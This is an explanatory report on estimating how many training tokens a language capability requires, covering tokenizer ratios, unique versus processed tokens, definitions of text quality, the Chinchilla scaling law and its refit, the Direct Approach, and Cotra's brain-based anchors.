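# How Many High-Quality Tokens a Language Capability Requires

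## What is counted when tokens are counted

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this by training on a large body of text. Forecasters, linguists and AI developers have tried to work out how much text a model needs to gain a given capability, such as telling a grammatical sentence from a faulty one, answering questions about the world, or using language as well as a person does. They measure this text in tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that software splits the text into before training.

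Their answers differ by many orders of magnitude. A fluent twelve-year-old has heard between 24 and 84 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text. The model in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) was trained on about 23 trillion tokens in its first phase alone. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reasoned from the computing power of the human brain and got far higher figures. Her median estimates for training an AI system that would transform the economy run from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ arithmetic operations, at about 10¹⁶ operations for each second of the system's experience. That implies 10¹⁵ to 10²² seconds of experience. If ordinary conversation filled those seconds, at 2.5 words a second, the low end would be over a hundred times the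 23 trillion tokens and the high end about a billion times.

All of these figures could be right, because they measure different things. Cotra's system has to do much more than speak fluently, and her unit is a second of experience, which need not contain any text. The number of tokens a capability needs is defined only for a given capability threshold, learner, text and way of counting. The threshold is the test and the score on it that count as success, and the learner is the model's architecture, size and training method.

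The evidence comes from four kinds of sources. Some forecasters extrapolate from how prediction errors shrink as training grows, or from the size of the brain. Experimenters train models on measured amounts of text and test them. Psychologists and linguists estimate how much language people take in. Some developers publish how much text they used to train the models they release.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

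A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. It usually leaves a common word whole and splits a rare one into several pieces, so a text has more tokens than words. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, rewritten 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues put the ratio for English at about 0.8 words per token. They ran three tokenizers on 1,000 random web pages and found 4.2 to 4.4 characters per token. Words on those pages averaged 5.5 characters, including the space, and 4.4 divided by 5.5 is 0.8. At that ratio, 100 million English words are about 125 million tokens.

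The ratio works for ordinary English prose but not for much else. GPT-4's tokenizer averages 4.41 characters per token on English web pages, 3.78 on computer code and 2.1 on modern Chinese poetry. The conversion is also easy to reverse by mistake. Villalobos and colleagues convert an average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words to "about 4.5 tokens", but their own ratio gives about 7.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Most of the adjusting happens in pretraining, the long first stage in which the model is trained only to predict the next token of general text. Developers usually add later stages, such as training on people's ratings of the model's answers, but published token counts normally refer to pretraining.

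Loss is the average error of those predictions. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ is the probability that it gave to the token that really came first, p₂ to the second, and so on for n tokens, then

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

Loss is measured in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm. A loss of 2 nats means the model gave the correct tokens a geometric average probability of about 13.5 percent. Lower loss is better, but no model reaches zero on real text, because people do not write predictably enough. The Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and others fitted in 2022, relates loss to the number of parameters and tokens. Its constant term, the irreducible loss, represents the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

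The Chinchilla law predicts the loss for given inputs, but it doesn't specify which loss corresponds to which level of performance, as Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They propose measuring how much of a model's output a trained expert needs to see before reliably telling it from human work. They treat this demanding threshold as an upper bound, since a program can play excellent Go in a style that no human would use.

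### The capability and the learner

Small models show most clearly how much depends on the choice of test. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on transcripts of the speech around children aged 6 to 36 months in twenty English-speaking families. One was a GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, with 124 million parameters. When it was trained on one family at a time, with 142,000 tokens on average, it picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 55 percent of the time. Training on all twenty families together, 2.8 million tokens, raised this to 67 percent, but its score on a test of everyday world knowledge stayed at 50 percent, the same as guessing.

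Large models show the same unevenness. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, correctly answered 71 percent of the factual questions in TriviaQA and 30 percent of those in Natural Questions. In both tests, the model had a few worked examples in the prompt and no reference text to consult. Whether 300 billion tokens are enough for "answering factual questions" therefore depends on which questions are meant.

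The number of tokens a capability requires can also depend on the size of the model. For the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI trained eight sizes of the model, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, each on 300 billion tokens. One of the tests, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage. Giving the models solved examples beforehand raised the largest model's accuracy by 10 percent and lowered the smallest model's by almost 20 percent. If the capability is picking up a task from examples, then on this test 300 billion tokens were enough for the largest model but not for the smallest. Feng and colleagues saw a milder effect of size among small models. After training on the same 2.8 million tokens, a GPT-2 with 39 million parameters scored 63 percent on the grammar test and the larger GPT-2 scored 67 percent.

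Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, lists what children may have that models lack: brain structure present from birth, sight and touch, and people who respond to them. He adds that part of the apparent difference between children and models could come from the tests, since children's tests tend to be simple and come with a lot of help.

### Unique and processed tokens

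The number of unique tokens is the size of the training corpus, with each passage counted once, while the number of processed tokens counts a passage every time the model trains on it. An epoch is one full pass over the corpus, so the two numbers differ if developers run several epochs or train on only part of the corpus.

GPT-3 is the standard case for confusion here. OpenAI assembled five bodies of text for it and then sampled from them unevenly, drawing more often on the ones it considered better:

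| Source | Tokens in the corpus | Epochs during training |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (web pages found through links) | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3.4 |

GPT-3's sources add up to 499 billion unique tokens, while training processed 300 billion. Training skipped more than half of the Common Crawl text and went through Wikipedia more than three times. The table implies that GPT-3 was trained on roughly 240 billion different tokens. This counts 44 percent of Common Crawl, 43 percent of Books2 and all of the other sources, and assumes that no Common Crawl page was repeated.

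Sources cite both of the larger numbers as the amount GPT-3 "was trained on". Frank gives 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, the size of the corpus. *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, a rough calculation of what brain-sized models would need, gives 3 × 10¹¹, the number of tokens processed during training.

For some models, the distinction between corpus size and tokens processed in training hardly matters. The corpus in *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's first model of that name, held about 1.4 trillion tokens, most of which were used once, though Wikipedia and books were used about twice. The distinction matters more when models are compared with children. The BabyLM competition capped the corpus at 100 million words but, as *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* points out, did not limit the number of epochs. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses a model from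 that setting with versions saved at up to 1,000 million words of training, about ten passes over the same corpus. Whether such a model had as much language as a child or ten times as much depends on which count is taken to correspond to what a child hears. Neither corresponds exactly, because children hear many phrases repeatedly but don't hear everything ten times over.

Repeated text is useful for training, so it matters whether a token count includes repeats. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that training for up to four epochs on the same text gave almost the same loss as training on an equal amount of fresh text. A capability that requires 400 billion processed tokens might then need only 100 billion unique ones.

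"Effective" tokens are not always counted the same way. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* reports 23 trillion effective tokens, which the developers calculated by multiplying the size of each source by its number of epochs. This is a count of processed tokens, and it is approximate because the sources were counted with different tokenizers. Villalobos and colleagues use "effective dataset size" for the amount of fresh text that would produce an equally capable model in a single pass. They cite estimates that this size levels off at 3 to 15 times the size of the corpus as the text is repeated, whereas a hundred epochs would multiply the first kind of count by a hundred.

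### What "high-quality" can mean

There is no accepted measure of text quality, and developers use the phrase "high-quality" in at least three ways.

The oldest sense of "high-quality" refers to a text's origin. Books, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles count as high-quality because editors or other readers have reviewed them, while a random web page does not. OpenAI followed this idea when it added Wikipedia and two collections of books to GPT-3's corpus.

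In another sense, high-quality text is text that passes an automatic filter. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and had 570 gigabytes left after filtering for similarity to a set of reference corpora. Such a filter measures how closely a page resembles the reference text, so it can reject a well-informed page because of its odd style or accept an uninformative one written in the right style.

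The remaining sense defines quality by results alone. Villalobos and colleagues use it as a working definition, which they admit is vague: one dataset is better than another of similar size if training on it gives higher performance. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) shows how developers test for this. They train models of 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each, taking 73 percent of the text from the web dataset being tested and keeping the other 27 percent the same, then compare the models' scores on ten tests. Under this definition, quality depends on the tests used, so the quality threshold and the capability threshold cannot be chosen independently.

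These rules select different text, and the difference can be large. In 2022 Villalobos and his co-authors assumed that high-quality data was about half web text and half curated material such as books and papers, and estimated the world stock at about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that models trained on carefully filtered web text could outperform those trained on curated collections. In their 2024 summary of the new version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues say that this finding raised their estimate of the high-quality stock fivefold. The estimate rose that much because they changed the rule for what to count, not because the web had grown fivefold in two years.

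The definitions differ even more on machine-written text. The German and English model was trained for several epochs on the top tier of its web data, together with passages that a model had rephrased, and the large medium-quality pools were left out. Any rule based on human editors would exclude the rephrased passages. Such a rule would presumably also exclude talk between parents and toddlers, as would a filter tuned to encyclopedia prose, even though children learn language from such talk.

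### Orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Researchers in this field compare estimates on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies by ten, because the estimates span too wide a range for an ordinary scale. If one metre stands for 23 trillion tokens, everything a child hears by the age of twelve takes up about five thousandths of a millimetre. The top of Cotra's range is more than three times as far away as the Moon.

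The logarithmic scale also suits how the errors arise, because most of these estimates are products of several uncertain quantities. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of text on the indexed web by multiplying the number of pages by the bytes per page and the tokens per byte. Their central figure is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The lower bound is 380 trillion below the central figure and the upper bound is 1,590 trillion above it, but each differs from it by a factor of about four.

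In orders of magnitude, the sources of confusion differ greatly in size. Mistaking words for tokens is an error of a tenth of an order of magnitude, while overlooking ten epochs of training is an error of a whole one. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* gives a range of 10¹² to 10²⁶ data points, which spans fourteen orders of magnitude, and Cotra's distribution for training computation spans more than twenty, according to Barnett and Besiroglu. Mistaking the size of GPT-3's corpus for the number of tokens it was trained on is an error of about 0.2 orders of magnitude. That doesn't affect Frank's argument, which concerns a gap of three to five orders of magnitude between people and models, but it would spoil a comparison between GPT-3 and another model trained on 400 billion tokens.

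## Estimates extrapolated from the loss curve

A model's loss falls smoothly as developers make it larger and train it on more text. A forecaster can fit a formula to that decline, choose a loss that represents some capability, and calculate how many tokens a model would need to reach it. Fitting the formula is fairly routine, although errors in the fit can distort the estimate. Choosing the loss is harder because the formula doesn't relate loss to capability.

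Work on calculating data requirements predates large language models. In *How much is enough?* (1995), Lauer proved that a simple learner makes at most twice the unavoidable number of errors if it has at least one example of each context it will meet. In *Conserving Fuel in Statistical Language Learning* (1995), Lauer estimated that if all contexts are equally common, an average of four examples per context brings errors to no more than 50 percent above that minimum.

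### The Chinchilla law and its correction

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and others trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted one formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The Chinchilla law, named after a model built by the team that proposed it, gives a language model's loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β. N is the model's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these last two terms shrink as N and D grow.

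The original constants are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the size term is 0.165 nats and the data term 0.302, which gives a loss of 2.160. Doubling the tokens lowers the data term to 0.248. The formula has no term for repetition or text quality.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that these constants are not the best fit to the data. They did not have the original results, so they recovered them from a chart that shows each training run as a coloured dot. A dot's position gives the model's size and the computation used to train it, and its colour gives the loss to within about 0.01 nats. They excluded five runs that had very few tokens for the model's size and fitted the same formula to the remaining 240. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α =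 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

The original fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped before it reached the best values, as one of Chinchilla's lead authors later confirmed. The paper also rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the original constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann's team used 20, in line with their two other methods of analysis. The refit resolves this inconsistency because it also implies about 20.

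Within the range of the data, the original and refitted constants predict nearly the same loss. For the model with 10 billion parameters, the refit gives a loss of 2.175, only 0.015 nats more than the original. But the two fits divide the loss differently. The part due to limited text, which more text can eventually remove, is 0.302 nats with the original constants and 0.197 with the refit, which has a larger irreducible part, E. This difference has little effect on predictions of the next model's loss, but it matters much more when estimating how much text would bring the loss close to E.

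### From a loss to a number of tokens

Solving the law for D gives

D = (B / (L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β).

The denominator is the part of the target loss left for the data term after subtracting the irreducible loss and the size term. If it is zero or negative, no amount of text is enough to reach the target. With the refit constants, for example, a model with 10 billion parameters cannot get below 1.978 nats, however much text it is trained on.

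To get a single answer, forecasters usually let the model grow along with the text. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and for a fixed number of operations the loss is lowest when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. This is the compute-optimal split. If x is the excess loss, L − E, then putting this condition into the law gives

D = ((α + β)/α × B/x)^(1/β).

The number of tokens therefore grows as (1/x)^(1/β). With the original constants, the exponent 1/β is about 3.5, so halving the excess loss takes 11 times as many tokens and cutting it to a tenth takes about 3,200 times as many. With the refit, the exponent is about 2.7, and the same reductions take nearly 7 times and about 540 times as many.

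Two forecasters who agree on the scaling law but choose target excess losses that differ by a factor of ten will be about three orders of magnitude apart in their token estimates. The estimate also depends on the exponent, β. If β changes by 0.02, or one standard error, while the refit curve's value at 100 billion tokens stays fixed, the number of tokens needed for an excess loss of a few thousandths of a nat changes by a factor of nearly two.

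### Matching people at next-token prediction

One possible target is the loss people would have at predicting the next token. A model that reached this loss would count as human-level.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, used two games to compare people with language models. In one, 60 participants read random passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer after each guess. They were right on 29 percent of their 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, beat every participant.

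Practice didn't help much. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which takes about five hours, and they scored between 26 and 32 percent. Unfamiliarity with word fragments may explain part of the gap between people and models. When the researchers kept only the tokens that were whole words, 62 percent of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether this was because the fragments had confused people or because the filter removed rare names, which models predict better.

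Loss, unlike accuracy, depends on the whole set of probabilities, which no one can write down for 50,000 possible tokens. In the other game, 54 participants therefore saw a passage with two possible continuations, one real and one generated by a small GPT-2, and said how likely each was to be the real one. Shlegeris and colleagues used 1,640 such comparisons to estimate human perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Their estimate was higher, and therefore worse, than the perplexity of GPT-2 models. This result is weaker than the one on accuracy because it rests on only 120 passages, some players found the scoring hard to understand, and the method gives worse scores to people who are bad at putting numbers on their confidence, whatever they know about language.

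An earlier estimate had people predicting text better than GPT-3, with a perplexity of 12 against 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues reject it because it came from asking people how human various sentences looked and extending a curve far beyond the models they had rated. In a separate experiment on a podcast transcript, 50 people together predicted 28 percent of the words and GPT-2 predicted 36 percent, which agrees better with the estimate by Shlegeris and colleagues.

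By this standard, the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 processed were more than enough for human-level language, but the standard can't be right, since the participants wrote more coherently than GPT-2 did. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to assign the right probabilities to every possible continuation, including details of spelling, layout and proper names that don't affect whether the text makes sense. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still plan badly.

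### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach instead starts from the test described earlier, which measures how much text an expert needs to tell a model from a person. The method converts that length into an excess loss.

Let p be the probabilities with which human text really continues, and q the probabilities that a model assigns. The model's average loss on human text splits exactly into two parts:

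loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the text, or how unpredictable it would be even to a perfect predictor. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over human text, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. The Chinchilla law also divides the loss into two parts, a constant E and an excess loss x that shrinks. If E equals the entropy, x is the divergence per token.

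The divergence also determines how fast a judge can tell whether a person or the model wrote a text. Suppose an ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities and starts with even odds. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds in favour of a person by p/q for that token. On a logarithmic scale this means adding ln(p/q), which averages x per token for human text. The judge stops when either answer reaches a chosen confidence. For 90 percent, the odds must reach 9 to 1, or ln 9 = 2.197 on the logarithmic scale. This procedure is a sequential probability ratio test, and Abraham Wald published its theory in 1945.

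When the judge stops, the answer is right nine times out of ten, so the average movement toward the right answer is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 = 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.758. At x per token, this takes 1.758/x tokens. If the model wrote the text, the calculation uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(q‖p). The loss does not measure that divergence, but the two are almost equal when p and q are close.

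Human judges miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a slowdown factor s: a person needs s times as many tokens as the ideal judge. One can also think of it as a person noticing only one clue in s. The average length k at which the judge recognises the model is then

k = s × 0.8 × ln 9 / x, and so x = s × 0.8 × ln 9 / k.

Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives it an excess loss of about 0.23 nats under the original constants. An ideal judge would recognise its text after 8 tokens on average. A judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 390 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

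Wald's test assumes independent observations, but each word in a text depends on what came before. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore simplify language in their derivation, treating it as a process whose statistics stay the same throughout and can be fully recovered from any long enough sample. They acknowledge that real language doesn't fit this description, since a word can depend on something arbitrarily far back.

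They present the result as an upper bound on what a capability requires. They argue that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a specialist's over the length of a whole task, the model must be at least as competent as the specialist at that task, because the expert would notice any incompetence. Their example is a chess program that a grandmaster can recognise only after 250 moves on average. Most games end long before that, so the program must play at about grandmaster level. Like the Go program mentioned earlier, a model might also reach this competence without copying people, and with less training.

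### A worked example

For 90 percent confidence, a length of 20,000 tokens and a slowdown of 50, the excess loss must be 50 × 1.758 / 20,000, or about 0.0044 nats. That length is about 16,000 English words, as much as a long scientific paper. The table shows how many tokens this requires with a compute-optimal split, and how many times more it would require if the judge were ten times sharper, which would reduce the slowdown to 5. The C4 row uses the constants in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which come from runs on C4, another collection of web text, with α and β set equal.

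| Constants | E | β | Tokens needed | Times more with slowdown 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 1.69 | 0.28 | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3,700 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.6934 | 0.2849 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3,200 |
| Fit to C4 | 1.87 | 0.353 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 690 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 0.3658 | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 540 |
| The same, with the five excluded runs | 1.89 | 0.452 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 160 |

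The choice of constants alone changes the estimate by a factor of about 4,000. Rounding β from four decimals to two doubles it, and restoring the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded cuts it to a twentieth. Their refit gives the most defensible estimate for the Chinchilla data, because it comes from a completed fit and agrees with the other methods of analysis. That estimate, 2.3 × 10¹⁶ tokens, is about 46 times the central estimate that Villalobos and colleagues give for all the text on the indexed web. The model would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ parameters and about 3 × 10³² training operations. With the unrounded original constants, training would take 6 × 10³⁴ operations. Both operation counts are within the range that Cotra derived from the size of the brain.

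The slowdown matters just as much. With the refit and a slowdown of 500, the same 20,000-token target takes about 43 trillion tokens, less than twice what the German and English model described earlier processed in its first phase. With a slowdown of 5, it takes 1.3 × 10¹⁹ tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurements of the slowdown, so they averaged the guesses of people at Epoch, the research institute where they worked. The result was a range of about 10 to 289, with a 15 percent chance that the slowdown is lower and a 15 percent chance that it is higher. Across this 29-fold range, the number of tokens varies by a factor of 10,000 with the refit and 140,000 with the original constants.

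They describe an experiment that would estimate the slowdown more precisely. Volunteers would uncover a text word by word and stop when they were 90 percent sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would be rewarded for stopping early and for being right about 90 percent of the time. The slowdown would be the number of words the volunteers needed divided by the number the ideal judge needs. The experiment would also test the method's assumption that the slowdown is the same for different models, which is far from certain. Anyone can notice when a weak model's text becomes incoherent, but a strong model's text might differ from human writing only in how often certain common words appear, and a reader could miss that for hundreds of pages.

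### What the irreducible loss stands for

The calculation assumes that E is the entropy of human text, but E is only a constant fitted using a particular formula and set of training runs. Its values in the table range from 1.69 to 1.89. The original value and the refit differ by 0.124 nats, about 28 times the excess loss in the worked example. Even the standard error of the refit value, 0.03, is seven times that excess loss.

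Suppose a model has a measured loss of 1.8216 on the same kind of text. According to the refit, it has reached the target, and a judge with a slowdown of 50 would need 20,000 tokens to recognise it. According to the original constants, it still has an excess loss of 0.128 nats, the same judge would need about 700 tokens, and training it would have taken only about 17 trillion tokens. Measuring the loss more precisely would not settle which is right.

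Using E in this way is defensible, because a sufficiently flexible type of model with unlimited text should approach the true probabilities, and the loss that remains is the entropy by definition. But actual models have a limited context window, the stretch of earlier text that they can take into account, and one type of model may not be able to learn every regularity in language. If E is more than 0.0044 nats above the true entropy, models of this type never reach the target. The 2.3 × 10¹⁶ tokens are then no longer an upper bound, because even an infinite corpus wouldn't make the model indistinguishable from people to this judge.

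E also depends on the text. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that the law applies only to the models and dataset in the Chinchilla experiments. They use it for tasks such as writing scientific papers, but such papers make up a small part of ordinary web text and may well have a different entropy and exponent. A model could lower its average loss on web text by getting better at forum posts and shop pages without getting any better at science.

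### Extending the curve beyond the data

None of the training runs behind the Chinchilla law used more than about 500 billion tokens. The refit answer in the worked example is 47,000 times that, and the unrounded original answer is nearly five million times that. The gap in computation is even larger. Training a model with 16 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes about 5 × 10²² operations, several billion times fewer than the 3 × 10³² in the example.

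Even much shorter extrapolations can be unreliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the law by the standard procedure to four sets of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. For each set, they then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. When they extended all the fits to 300 times the largest computation in the data, the estimates of the computation needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

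Better fitting removes only part of this spread. The standard procedure had found constants whose error, by its own measure, was 2 to 180 percent higher than the lowest possible. But on an artificial dataset, two fits that Mlodozeniec and Frei proved were within 1 percent of the lowest possible error still differed 75-fold, because the data did not contain enough information to choose between them.

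Other work from 2026 raises doubts about the formula as well as its constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla law describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but predicts held-out runs less accurately as their compute gets further from that of the fitted runs. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that couples the size and data terms instead of just adding them. On one large set of runs, this formula had less than half the Chinchilla law's error when extrapolated to more tokens. At the points farthest from the fitted data, its error was only slightly lower (2.32 against 2.46), although the improvement was large when the fit used only an L-shaped selection of the runs. A formula that predicts better at moderate distances may therefore not do so at very long ones.

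*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and found that its practical advice on dividing a fixed amount of computation between parameters and tokens held up. That advice depends on the two exponents relative to each other, and its robustness does little to support estimates of how many tokens a capability requires. In the refit, restoring the five excluded runs changes the exponent for the best model size only from 0.513 to 0.512, but it reduces the number of tokens in the worked example by a factor of about 20.

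### Deriving the exponent from language

A theory of why loss falls at a certain rate would justify extending the curve better than a good fit does. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers such a theory for the data exponent. The theory uses two properties of a text that can be measured separately from the curve it is meant to predict.

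One of them is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens as they get farther apart. At a distance of n tokens, its strength falls roughly as n^(−c). (The paper calls this exponent β, but it isn't the β of the Chinchilla law.) A model can learn to use a connection only if it stands out from chance, and in a corpus of P tokens the chance variation shrinks as 1/√P. Setting the connection's strength equal to the chance variation gives the longest distance over which the model can use earlier text. That distance grows as P^(1/(2c)).

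The other property is how much a longer context improves prediction. As the number of preceding tokens, n, increases, uncertainty about the next token approaches a limit, and the gap above that limit shrinks as n^(−γ). If a model quickly learns everything it can within its usable distance, its loss above the limit depends only on that distance. Combining the two relationships, this excess loss falls as P^(−γ/(2c)). The data exponent is therefore γ/(2c), which can be calculated without fitting a curve of loss against tokens.

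Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories they measured γ = 0.34 and c = 0.88, which gives an exponent of about 0.19. For WikiText they measured γ = 0.27 and c = 0.94, which gives about 0.14. They then trained small models from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the losses fell at close to the predicted rates. The measured γ was nearly the same for different model designs, as expected if γ is a property of the text.

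If this holds more generally, a forecaster could estimate the exponent for scientific papers or conversation directly instead of using the one for web text. The theory also gives a reason to expect different exponents for different texts. Such differences matter because cutting excess loss tenfold takes over a hundred thousand times as many tokens at an exponent of 0.19, and over ten million times as many at 0.14.

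But these exponents can't directly replace the Chinchilla fits' exponents of 0.28 to 0.37. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the loss itself, whereas the Chinchilla exponent describes the loss after E is subtracted, and leaving a constant in makes a curve look flatter. Their theory also doesn't give B or E. They expect different designs to share an exponent but differ, perhaps substantially, in the factor in front of it, and the token count depends on that factor raised to the power 1/β.

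The tests also covered only short distances. With the largest training sets, the models could use a few tens of tokens of context, or a few sentences, while the worked example requires a model that stays convincing over 20,000 tokens. In WikiText, the connection between tokens weakens at a different rate beyond short distances, but the prediction uses only the short-distance rate. The theory also assumes that a model learns quickly within its usable distance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for simpler learners, and they leave open whether an unknown design could learn faster than any current model.

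### Competence without imitation

Even if the loss curve were known perfectly, indistinguishable text may not be the right target. A judge can recognise a model by habits unrelated to ability, such as overusing certain phrases or punctuating with unusual consistency. To bring the excess loss down to 0.0044 nats, a model must copy all such habits at nearly the right frequencies, which may take most of its training text. The experiments on next-token prediction also suggest that this target is too strict, since people write well despite being poor at predicting the next token.

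Barnett and Besiroglu accept this point, but it means that their upper bound can be very loose. The 23 trillion tokens of the German and English model are a thousandth of the refit answer, and the method doesn't show which capabilities appear that early and which appear only near the end.

There is also a problem in the other direction, because a model that reproduces typical scientific papers will produce typical papers, whereas research aims to find something that existing papers don't contain. Papers also leave out most of the work behind them, including the failed experiments. Keeping up a convincing argument for 20,000 tokens plausibly requires the kind of reasoning that appears on the page, but it is less convincing evidence that a model can do work that requires observing the world.

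Choosing a value for k raises the same difficulty, and Barnett and Besiroglu consider it a larger source of uncertainty than the law itself. They guess that k for transformative work lies between about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens, again with a 15 percent chance that it is lower and a 15 percent chance that it is higher. With the refit, the upper figure requires over 30,000 times as many training tokens as the lower one. In their 2023 paper, they suggest checking how far the method's upper bounds exceed the true values by trying it on noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where people already know how much computation it took to reach human level. They do not carry out this test in the paper.

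## Estimates based on the size of the brain

A forecaster who works from the loss curve has to pick a target loss. Starting from the human brain avoids that choice because human language ability is the target. If a model with about as much capacity as a brain could do what people do, the forecaster only has to work out how much training a model of that size needs. Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Biological Anchors, takes this approach to estimate when developers could afford the computation to train a model with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Estimating the amount of training data is one step in that calculation.

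### From the brain to a number of data points

Cotra's formula is

training operations = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points a model of that size needs. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point.

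Her central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second. She multiplies this by ten to allow for the quality of the designs available in 2020, so F is 10¹⁶.

Cotra converts operations to parameters by looking at existing neural networks, which perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. A model working at human speed might process an input between once every ten seconds and ten times a second, given that people speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. These ranges imply 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central value is 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

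She based K and α on a mix of machine-learning theory and experiments, as Epoch AI explains in its 2022 summary of the report. Both are uncertain, but a worked example about learning video games uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. (The example prints 10¹¹, the model's operations per second, where the formula needs its 3 × 10⁹ parameters, but the answer matches the parameters.) With these values, the brain-sized model needs

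1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points.

This is on the high side for Cotra's report. Dividing her published medians for total computation by 10¹⁶ operations and by the median horizon lengths gives between 3 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁴ data points.

Cotra also considers a far smaller model, with one parameter for each of the 750 million bytes in the human genome. The same rule gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ data points, 30,000 times fewer, though each data point would last for years. She doubts that researchers could build such a model soon, because it would have to perform millions of operations per parameter, whereas ordinary networks perform at most a hundred. If so few parameters were enough, training a model to learn new video games as fast as a person would have cost only about $2 million, but nobody had managed it.

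### Horizon length

The horizon length is the average amount of data a model must process before it is clear whether a small change to the model has improved or worsened its performance. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the idea to Cotra's report. The horizon might be the length of a sentence for a true-or-false question about that sentence, or years for a business plan.

Cotra calls this her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible. She divides the possibilities into three ranges and, according to Epoch AI, gives them the weights below. The last column multiplies the median horizon by 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points.

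| Horizon | Range | Median | Weight | Subjective seconds of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 15% | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 30% | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 20% | 2 × 10²² |

The horizon contributes more to the spread than any other step. It varies by a factor of a billion, while the 10,000-fold range in parameters becomes a 1,600-fold range in data points, from 4 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶.

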